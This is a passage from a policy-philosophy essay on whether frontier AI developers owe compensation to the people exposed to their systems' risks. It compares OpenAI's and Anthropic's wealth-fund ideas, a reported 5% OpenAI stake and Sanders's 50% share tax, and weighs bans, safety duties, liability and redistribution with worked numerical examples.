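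A trial also has a limited number of participants and an end date, so a committee can estimate the risks to participants and what the sponsor should give them. People may keep finding new uses for a frontier system for months after its release, and by then its successor may be out. A developer's risks can also reach people it never chose, whereas a trial sponsor chooses its host community.

These differences make it harder to say how much a developer owes and to whom, but they don't show that it owes nothing. If a research sponsor owes something to volunteers, it is hard to see why a developer should owe nothing to people who never volunteered. Each person may be owed only a little, because living in a world with chatbots is usually much less dangerous than taking an untested drug.

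### Access to the product

Reasonable availability would require developers to make their systems available to the people exposed to the risk. Developers do fairly well by this standard, since most ChatGPT users pay nothing. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's April 2026 paper *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* treats access to AI as comparable to literacy or electricity.

But people may not get the system whose risks they bear. In *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, Gardels quotes OpenAI's argument that taking part in the AI economy should depend on access to useful and affordable AI, not on "access to the most powerful models". The most powerful models probably also carry the most serious risks. A drug company would not meet the standard if it tested a new medicine in a village and then supplied an older one.

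OpenAI has a good reason for the distinction, because some systems may be too dangerous to release widely. A vaccine can protect even the neighbours of the people who take it, but a model that helps people break into computers endangers more people as more criminals get access to it. Reasonable availability could therefore increase the risk it is supposed to compensate people for.

It also does little for people who don't use the product. Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants Americans to own a piece of AI*, compares AI with electricity in the 1930s, when only about 10% of rural Americans had it because private companies would not serve unprofitable areas. The federal government intervened, but its Norris Dam in Tennessee displaced more than 15,000 people. Landowners received some compensation, while sharecroppers and tenant farmers got nothing. Cheap electricity for the region hardly compensated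 a tenant farmer who had lost his living to the dam.

### A return that matches risk and contribution

The fair benefits standard would let developers provide benefits as money, services or anything else, as long as the level was fair. Suppose a fund pays 8 to everyone in the earlier breakdown.

| | Before payment | 8 to everyone | 14 to contributors, 10 to bystanders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 50 | 58 | 50 |
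| Contributors | 15 | 23 | 29 |
| Bystanders | −5 | 3 | 5 |

Both schemes cost the same and leave everyone better off. An equal payment makes sense as compensation for a risk that everyone bears equally, but it gives an illustrator whose drawings trained the model no more than someone who only uses it. The scheme in the last column fits the standard better because it accounts for what people contributed and what they already receive. However, it would be much harder to administer, since someone would have to find out who contributed what.

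The standard also requires the people who bear the risk to help decide what they receive. OpenAI asked for comments on its paper by email and, according to OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), received more than 400 responses by June. It also offered research grants of up to $100,000 for work on these and related ideas. This is useful consultation, but OpenAI can ignore the responses and chooses who gets the grants.

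### What people most need

Under London's human development approach, the test would be whether a system helps a community's own institutions meet its members' most important needs. A malaria vaccine can be judged by whether it protects people from malaria, but a developer can claim that a general-purpose system will help with almost any need. That claim is too easy to make, so we should look at what the developer does, such as making the system work in local languages and in clinics with unreliable electricity.

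Under this approach, a developer might help poorly funded hospitals protect their computers, or help health ministries detect new diseases. Both would meet existing needs and reduce dangers that AI may increase. A yearly payment to Americans would not meet the needs of a hospital in Malawi or reduce the dangers it faces.

Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) describes its principles as global but starts with the United States, because the company is based there and Americans use its Claude models more than people in any other country do. That is a sensible place to begin a policy about jobs, but a product's risks may matter most in countries that use it less. A country with weak hospitals could suffer badly from an engineered disease even if few of its people use Claude.

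### What OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed

OpenAI's April paper proposes a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in economic growth from AI. The fund would invest in AI companies and in other firms that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI leaves policymakers and companies to work out where the initial money would come from.

The missing detail determines whether the developer's owners pay anything. If a government uses taxes to buy shares at the market price, the owners lose nothing because they receive full value. Citizens may profit from the investment, but nobody has paid them for bearing a risk. If the developer donates the shares, its owners pay by giving up the value of those shares.

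Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) lists national wealth funds among several ideas for a future with dramatic job losses or worsening inequality. The company says these ideas are not necessarily its own positions, but according to the findings in the Senate bill discussed below, Anthropic "has proposed" such a fund. The list also includes taxes on computing power and on the text that models generate, which Anthropic thinks deserve serious study even though they would reduce its revenue.

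Anthropic's June 2026 framework is more definite. According to Fortune (2026), the framework covers unemployment of 5%, 10% and an "unprecedented" level, and suggests wealth funds and shared ownership only for the last. Unemployment was 4.3% at the time. People could therefore face a serious danger for years without receiving anything from such a fund, as long as they kept their jobs.

Neither company commits in its paper to paying anyone. By December 2026, the United States still had no public AI fund for the companies to pay into.

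### Five per cent of OpenAI

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5% of the company. Sam Altman wanted every leading American developer to give the same share to a fund modelled on Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth. The stake was worth about $42.6 billion at OpenAI's March valuation, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. That is about $320 for each of about 133 million American households, according to The Algorithm, a newsletter from MIT Technology Review.

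At OpenAI's November valuation of $1.25 trillion, the stake would be worth $62.5 billion, or about $470 per household. But a wealth fund normally keeps its assets and pays out some of the return. If it paid out 5% of its value a year, each household would get about $23.50 a year from OpenAI's shares.

Altman's own earlier idea was more generous. In 2021 he proposed that all companies above a certain size, not only AI companies, give a fund 2.5% of their market value each year, payable in shares. If the fund kept the shares, it would own more than 5% of each company by the third year and half after about 28 years.

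The reported offer goes to Americans, and its size does not depend on how dangerous OpenAI's systems are. A 5% owner can also lose every vote. The government had more influence without owning any shares. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request six days before news of the talks. Prospect suggests that 5% could be a bargain for Altman if it made the government less willing to regulate his company.

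The July talks were at an early stage, and other developers had not indicated that they would take part. In late November, Mint's *'Maybe I should do it'* still described the stake only as something Altman had discussed in July. A deal might need an act of Congress, but CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* cites a Cato Institute analyst who says the administration acquired its holdings without congressional approval.

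### Half of every large AI company

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on 18 June 2026. It would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in newly issued shares, on companies with more than $200 million a year in AI sales. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to the government, leaving the original owners with half the company. Whenever the company issued more shares later, it would have to give the fund an equal number.

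Founders, investors and employees who hold shares would bear the cost, regardless of how much risk their company creates. The bill covers data centres, computing equipment and advanced robotics as well as large AI models, so a careful chip maker would give up the same half as a reckless developer.

Sanders estimates in his summary of the bill that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. This is 5% of the fund, or $350 billion, divided among roughly 340 million people. But Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) explains that the fund could not sell its shares, so the money would have to come from dividends, and Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies are not profitable. For the fund to get 5% a year on its half of OpenAI, the company would have to pay it about $31 billion a year and pay its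 other owners the same amount, while still making heavy losses.

Congress would also have to decide how to use the money, which could go to health care, education or housing instead of cash payments. The $1,000 is therefore only an estimate of what the fund could pay each person, which the bill doesn't guarantee. Even $350 billion is only about 3% of the nearly $12 trillion that Prospect says American workers earned in 2024, so it would not replace many lost wages. And if an AI system caused a disaster, the shares might collapse just when the victims needed the money.

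The bill's findings attribute AI's value to "humanity's collective intelligence" and conclude that the wealth must benefit humanity, but the payments would go to the American people. Shared among everyone alive, $350 billion would come to about $43 a year each. For a poor person, that could matter more than $1,000 does to a rich American. A Kenyan writer whose work trained a model also has much the same claim as a writer from Vermont whose work did.

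The bill is much stronger on control. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president from lists supplied by congressional leaders, would vote the fund's shares and choose people to sit on company boards. Those board members could put public safety or workers' welfare ahead of profit without being sued for it. With exactly half the votes, the commission could usually block a decision but not force one through.

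Two details weaken this protection. In his summary, Sanders promises a commissioner with expertise in AI safety, but the bill requires only experience in developing, deploying or governing AI. A former executive could qualify after two years away from the industry. The bill also forbids the commission from using its votes in ways that coordinate how rival companies compete. This rule is meant to protect competition, but it might prevent the commission from making all the companies delay a dangerous kind of system together. If it could delay only one company at a time, each could object that a rival would go ahead anyway.

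BillTrack50's August listing (2026) shows the bill with one sponsor and no action since Sanders introduced it and it was referred to the Senate Finance Committee the same day. Congress is very unlikely to pass the bill before the current term ends in early January, when it would lapse. Sanders has also been pressing for a permanent ban on superintelligence, and TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that he plans to revive that legislation in January.

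| Proposal | Who would pay | Who would receive | Does the amount depend on risk? | Does it transfer control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | Not decided | Citizens | No | No |
| Wealth funds on Anthropic's list | Probably governments, as investors | Citizens | No | Perhaps some |
| The 5% stake | Developers' owners | Americans | No | Very little |
| Sanders's bill | Owners of large AI companies | Americans | No | Yes, to a US commission |

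### When the public profits from the risk

Gioino reports the Cato Institute's objection that Norway and Alaska built their funds from resources they already owned, whereas this bill would take shares from private companies. A defender could answer that developers also took much from other people without paying, but that answer works better against a developer that trained on illustrators' drawings than against a company that makes cooling equipment.

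Cato also objects that a government can't regulate a company neutrally if it owns part of it. Prospect makes a similar point about Norway, which has a large oil fund and still issues licences for drilling in the Arctic. This is weak evidence about funds, because Norway would earn money from oil even without one. The worry is still reasonable, and it could arise in the worked example if the people exposed to the risk own part of the developer and receive that part of its gain.

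| Public's stake | Exposed people's net, fast version | Exposed people's net, slower, safer version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 28 |
| 5% | 24 | 31.1 |
| 50% | 60 | 59 |

People exposed to the risk do better with the safer version if they have a small stake or none. If they own more than about 44%, they do better on average with the fast version. Choosing it need not be a mistake, since it has the larger surplus and they get much of it. A commission that approved the fast version might be doing what the owners wanted.

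Public ownership is much worse for people outside the country. Suppose half of the people exposed to the risk live abroad, with the same benefits and risks as the rest, but only Americans share in the fund. A stake of about 22% would then be enough to make Americans better off with the fast version, while the foreigners would lose a total of 4. Public ownership could therefore give a whole country the same reason a company has to take risks with foreigners.

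### Whether governments would bid the benefits down

Critics in Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026) expect the bill to drive AI companies abroad. If they are right, governments that want to host these companies could each accept less than the last, as London and Zollman predict for communities that want to host trials.

The competition could be even worse with AI. A community that turns down a trial at least avoids its burdens. But suppose a new AI system imposes an expected harm of 1 on each of ten countries, no matter where the developer has its offices. A country that turns the developer away still bears that harm, so it has no reason to ask for compensation for it as a condition of hosting. If it wants the jobs, it may even offer the developer a subsidy.

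Local costs would limit this. Gioino cites a Carnegie Mellon estimate that data centres could raise average American electricity bills by 8% by 2030, and a country can avoid such costs by refusing to host the centres. But the bidding would not make a host ask for compensation for the other nine countries.

The United States is in a stronger position than most communities that compete for trials, because the leading developers already have their staff, investors and many of their customers there. Sanders's bill would also keep taxing a company that moved abroad if its managers stayed in the United States or most of its shareholders remained the same. That would make leaving less attractive, though a founder might still start the next company elsewhere. A small country that asked for 5% of a developer would have much less to bargain with.

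Taxing companies according to where their customers are would be harder to avoid, since a developer can move its headquarters more easily than its customers. Anthropic's 2025 paper includes a proposal of this kind from David Gamage, a tax expert. Such a tax would give countries with many users a share of the gains even if they hosted no developers. A country with few paying customers would still get very little, however much risk it bore.

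## Prohibiting, regulating or leaving alone

Usually only a government can impose a ban on dangerous systems or a scheme that takes money or shares from developers. Showing that developers wrong people is not enough to justify either. In Wertheimer's terms, exploitation can have a lot of moral weight but little moral force, meaning that it may be seriously wrong and still give the state no good reason to stop it, because stopping it would hurt the people it wrongs.

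The earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry compares two men who each get $100 a week from a shopkeeper. One threatens to bomb the shop and the other offers to clean it every night. The state should obviously stop the first man. If the cleaner charges too much, it is far less clear that the state should do anything, because the shopkeeper can turn him down and lose nothing. On one common view, the state may interfere only with people who harm others or violate their rights. A trader who sells water to disaster victims for $12 a bottle may be greedy, but he arguably does neither.

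Bystanders to AI have no offer to turn down. If a developer leaves them worse off, a government can act for the same reason it stops a factory from poisoning a river, without needing a theory of exploitation. It is harder to decide what the government should do for users, who gain from the system and accept its terms.

### What a ban would take away

Most victims of mutually beneficial exploitation were in trouble before the exploiter arrived. Forbidding the sale of the $12 bottle does not relieve the buyer's thirst. Allen Wood therefore warns, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that interference may end up "consigning the vulnerable person to an even worse fate than being exploited". For example, having no job can be much worse than having an exploitative one. Zwolinski wrote in 2007, as Faraci notes, that there is "a large gulf" between calling sweatshops evil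 and concluding that anyone should prohibit, boycott or regulate them.

Wood's warning does not apply equally to everyone exposed to AI risk. The table uses the earlier breakdown, on the assumption that the slower, safer version would cut each person's expected harm from 10 to 2 without changing the benefits.

| | Fast version | No release at all | Safer version only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 50 | 0 | 58 |
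| Contributors | 15 | 0 | 23 |
| Bystanders | −5 | 0 | 3 |
| Developer, per exposed person | 80 | 0 | 62 |

A complete ban leaves users worse off by 50 and contributors by 15, but bystanders better off by 5. Banning only the fast version would be better for all three groups if the developer then released the safer one. The warning also applies only if people gain from the deal in the first place. If the expected harm were above 60 instead of 10, even users would do better with no release.

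The right remedy also depends on the complaint. Some critics of international surrogacy object that women in poor countries may earn as little as 10% of what American surrogates earn. If low pay is the problem, a minimum fee would make more sense than a ban, which reduces the pay to nothing. Other critics think that nobody should sell a pregnancy at any price, so a higher fee would not satisfy them.

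A government can also leave a deal legal but refuse to enforce parts of it. If an AI company's terms made a freelance translator give up her right to sue, a court could strike out that clause without taking away her subscription.

### Reasons to interfere anyway

Paternalism, which means interfering with people for their own good, can't easily justify stopping a deal that does them good. But someone may know that a deal is better than nothing without knowing that she could get a better one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a "soft" paternalist could step in on her behalf. In the worked example, the exposed might realise that they are 20 better off but not that another version would have left them 28 better off. Making the developer publish the comparison would give them that information. This would help a user who can switch to another product, but a bystander could do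 little except complain to her government.

A government might instead forbid exploitation simply because it is immoral. Feinberg objected that a wrong that is bad for nobody seems a poor reason for a law. The earlier entry answers that the customer who pays $30 for a shovel in the blizzard is worse off than she would have been at the usual $15, so the wrong does have a victim. This doesn't yet justify a law, since forbidding the $30 sale helps her only if the shopkeeper would rather sell at $15 than keep the shovel. The entry adds that civilised life may require a disposition not to take unfair advantage of people, even if the state should not punish those who lack it.

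Richard Arneson's argument in *Exploitation and outcome* (2013) is about such general habits and norms. He starts from a conflict between ordinary morality and act consequentialism, the view that we should always do whatever has the best outcome. Exploiting someone seems wrong even when it would produce the best outcome available. Arneson tries to reconcile the two with a "multi-level" theory, which judges acts by their outcomes but can also support general norms because of what happens when people live by them. *Who is Wronged by Wrongful Exploitation* describes his view as an indirect consequentialist account of why norms against exploitation are valuable.

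Such a norm could do good even if some exploitative deals, considered individually, are better than no deal. A developer that considers only its own release can easily persuade itself that giving the people exposed to the risk 20 is better than giving them nothing. If it expects customers and employees to condemn greedy terms, it may offer 30 from the start. But if the norm mostly scares companies away from poor customers, its effects count against it, so a defender needs evidence about how companies respond.

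In *Exploitation and Consequentialism* (2016), Ruth Sample concludes that Arneson's account may be coherent but does not adequately explain why exploitation is wrong. She may be right, since victims' complaints seem to be about what happened to them, not about the effects of a norm. A government has less reason to worry about this, because it can judge a rule by its effects without explaining why exploitation is wrong.

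### How much a government can demand

Wertheimer's strategic argument applies when the stronger party would accept worse terms rather than lose the deal. If the law forbids a lone rescuer from charging a fortune, he may well do the rescue for a reasonable price. The stranded person would have paid the fortune, so the law gets her a lower price than she could have negotiated. The argument fails in a highly competitive market, because sellers cannot afford to offer better terms.

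Suppose the developer nets 80 in one country and could net 60 by taking its system elsewhere. The government can make it give up at most 20, which would raise the gain of the people exposed to the risk from 20 to 40. If the government demands more, the developer leaves.

In practice the government won't know that the developer could net 60 elsewhere, and the developer has an incentive to exaggerate the figure. Suppose the government knows only that it is between 50 and 70, with every amount equally likely. If the developer leaves and takes the danger with it, the exposed end up with 0. If the danger stays, as it would if criminals could use the system from abroad, they lose their benefits and still bear the expected harm of 10.

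| The government demands | Chance the developer stays | Average for the exposed if the danger leaves too | Average if the danger stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20 | 20 |
| 10 | 100% | 30 | 30 |
| 15 | 75% | 26.3 | 23.8 |
| 20 | 50% | 20 | 15 |
| 25 | 25% | 11.3 | 3.8 |

The best demand is 10, which the developer would certainly accept. Demanding 20 would be right if the government's average guess were exactly correct, but under uncertainty it does people no good, and it makes them worse off if the danger stays. A cautious government would therefore ask for less than it thinks the developer can afford. It could ask for more if several countries made the same demand, since the developer would then have fewer places to go.

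John Locke noticed another limit when he defended a merchant who charged more for corn in Dunkirk. He thought that if merchants could not make high profits in good markets to cover their losses in bad ones, this would "quickly put an end to merchandising". Suppose a company must spend 18 on research for a one-in-four chance of a system that earns it 80. Its average earnings are 20, for an average profit of 2. If the government takes 20 from every successful company, average earnings fall to 15, which is less than the research costs, so companies have no financial reason to try. The government can take at most 8 from each successful company without stopping the research, even though a company that has earned 80 seems able to pay much more.

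If competition has already removed the developer's profit, the government has no profit to transfer, but the terms may still be unfair to some people. Competing companies may pass their savings to users as lower prices while bystanders go on bearing the risk. A charge that cost each user 5 and paid 5 to each bystander would leave each user with 45 instead of 50 and each bystander with 0 instead of −5. The money would come from users, whose purchases help to create the danger, and not from the developer's profits.

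Frontier AI has features of both situations. Few companies can afford to train the most capable models, which gives them some of the lone rescuer's power. But OpenAI and Anthropic have both been running operating losses, so a tax on their current profits would raise almost nothing. Investors expect very large profits later. If they are right, the strategic argument will become much stronger. A government could prepare for that by passing a tax that applies only above a certain level of profit. If competition removes those profits, a charge for risk will still make sense.

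### Wages in Indonesia and loans in Oregon

Defenders of sweatshops often predict that pressure to raise wages will put workers out of work. The economists Ann Harrison and Jason Scorse tested this in Indonesia, where activists campaigned in the 1990s against factories that supplied foreign clothing and shoe brands. The economists compared wage growth in foreign-owned and exporting factories in the industries and districts that activists targeted with wage growth elsewhere, before and after the campaigns began. Real wages rose a great deal in the targeted factories. Investment and profits fell, and smaller factories became more likely to close, but Harrison and Scorse found no significant effect on employment.

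The strategic argument predicts this result for companies that have profits to give up. The result also weakens the assumption that outsiders must choose between an unfairly paid job and no job. However, the pressure came from campaigns against brands with reputations to protect, and a law covering every factory could have different effects. The closures among smaller factories suggest that some employers had little profit to give up.

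Lending has a much longer history of regulation. The medieval Church treated charging interest as a sin, and canon law prohibited it. Thomas Aquinas worried that people often borrow out of necessity, so their consent is not fully voluntary. Modern laws more often limit interest than forbid it.

In 2007 Oregon limited the price of payday loans, which are small, expensive loans that people usually repay from their next wages. A lender could charge interest of 36% a year plus a fee of $10 for each $100, and had to lend for at least 31 days, so borrowing $100 for a month cost about $13. The economist Jonathan Zinman used surveys from before and after the change to compare payday borrowers in Oregon with those in neighbouring Washington, which did not adopt the limit. Payday borrowing fell in Oregon compared with Washington, and some former borrowers turned to alternatives that were probably worse,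 such as overdrafts and late payment of bills. His results suggest that Oregon borrowers became worse off financially on average.

Zinman's study covers only the first months after the change, and people might have adjusted later. Still, its findings are a good example of what Wood feared. The law made an expensive loan harder to get and did nothing about the bill the borrower needed to pay.

Together, the two studies give some support to interfering where the stronger party has profits to lose and a reason to stay. They are weaker evidence about AI, because the main risks from a factory or lender end when it closes, while those from an AI developer may remain after it leaves a country.

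### Removing the vulnerability

Wood suggests redistribution as an alternative to interfering with deals. If sweatshop workers had an adequate safety net, fewer would accept bad jobs, and employers would have to offer more. The government would not need to calculate a fair wage or decide which employers were exploiting people.

The same could work for the translator. If she would otherwise have nothing, she may accept any terms that leave her slightly better off. If a safety net guarantees her 15, a company has to leave her with more than 15 to keep her. The safety net also makes her less dependent on the company's goodwill, which would matter to someone who thinks the wrong is domination.

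A universal basic income, a payment to everyone whether or not they work, is one version of this idea. Stuart White objects that it would itself allow exploitation, since people who could work but chose not to would live off other people's efforts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives several replies. A basic income might encourage work more than existing welfare programmes do, by letting low earners keep more of each extra dollar. It would also give something in return to the many people who do no paid work but look after children or relatives. Philippe van Parijs argues that people are owed an equal share of scarce resources such as land before questions of reciprocity arise. His reply is especially useful if much of the value of AI comes from knowledge that nobody alive produced, though that is difficult to establish.

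Wood's alternative, redistribution, addresses the complaint of people who accept bad terms because they are poor. It mostly fails to address the complaint of bystanders, who never accepted any terms. A richer hospital can pay for better computer security, but no level of income protects a person against an engineered disease. Redistribution would also leave the developer free to release the fast version.

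### Four responses to frontier AI

Governments could ban an AI system, impose safety duties, make developers pay for harm, or take a share of their gains. The figures below apply if the developer stays in the country and the government spends whatever it collects on the people exposed to the risk.

| Response | Exposed / developer | Unfair share | Unpaid risk | Domination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on any release | 0 / 0 | Removed, along with the gains | Removed | Decision moves to the government |
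| Duty to use the safer version | 28 / 62 | Mostly remains | Falls from 10 to 2 | Developer has less discretion |
| Payment for all expected harm | 30 / 70 | Reduced | Removed | Mostly remains |
| Tax of 20, or shares worth as much | 40 / 60 | Reduced further | Covered on average, but the developer pays no more for taking more risk | Remains, unless the shares carry enough votes |

A ban makes most sense when the harm could be so large or permanent that no payment would make up for it. It is a very wasteful way to correct an unfair share, because it destroys the disputed gains.

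Safety duties address the bystander's complaint better than the user's. In the earlier breakdown, they turn the bystander's loss of 5 into a gain of 3 without anyone having to find and pay her. They also reduce the developer's gain by 18, nearly all of the 20 it would give up before leaving. If the developer also had to pay for the remaining harm of 2, the exposed would get 30 and the developer 60, and the government could demand nothing more without driving it away. With a tax on the fast version, the exposed would average 40. They therefore have to decide whether being safer is worth 10 to them.

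The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. A law that California passed in 2025 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. These safety duties don't change how much of the profit a developer keeps. Two other provisions are more relevant to how gains are shared. The EU Act requires developers to have a policy for respecting copyright, including when rights holders have opted out of having their work used. This lets some contributors withhold their work, though it sets no price for it. California's law also provides for planning a public computing cluster, which could give researchers computing resources they can't otherwise afford, but not a share of developers' profits.

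Safety rules can also make the division of gains worse. In the early nineteenth century, the French economists Charles Comte and Jean-Baptiste Say saw the state as a main instrument of exploitation because favoured industries used it to gain protection and monopoly power. If only the largest AI companies can afford to comply with a safety rule, the rule may keep out rivals who would have lowered prices. That is a reason to write the rule carefully and watch prices afterwards, but it hardly justifies letting a bystander bear the danger.

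Liability charges for risk more directly than a tax does, but it can fail when the harm is rare and very large. If a developer with assets of 300 creates a 1% chance of a disaster that costs 1,000, the expected harm is 10, but the developer's expected liability is only 3 because it cannot pay more than 300. Compulsory insurance could cover the rest if the insurer were able to pay 1,000 when all the claims arrived at once. The insurer would also have a financial reason to inspect the developer's safeguards. This would limit the developer's discretion somewhat, although the insurer might ignore any harm it didn't have to pay for.

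Taxes and public shareholdings help most with unfair shares, and their effect on power depends on who controls them. Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*, reports that David Sacks, who had advised Donald Trump on AI, opposed the Sanders bill because direct government ownership could let officials shape what people read and make benefits depend on approved behaviour. Sacks was describing an extreme outcome, but the republican philosophers' worry about unchecked power applies to governments as well as companies, because a person is no freer when an official holds that power over her than when a chief executive does.

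Trump himself sounded more favourable to sharing the gains. According to Ma, he said in June 2026 that Americans could become partners in AI companies, and that "by doing that, they're going to like it better". He may be right, but a payment could make people like AI without matching the risk they bear. The payment could also weaken the pressure for safety rules if people began to depend on it. Courts can apply a safety duty or a liability rule to every company in the same way, which gives officials less room for favours and threats than a board seat would.
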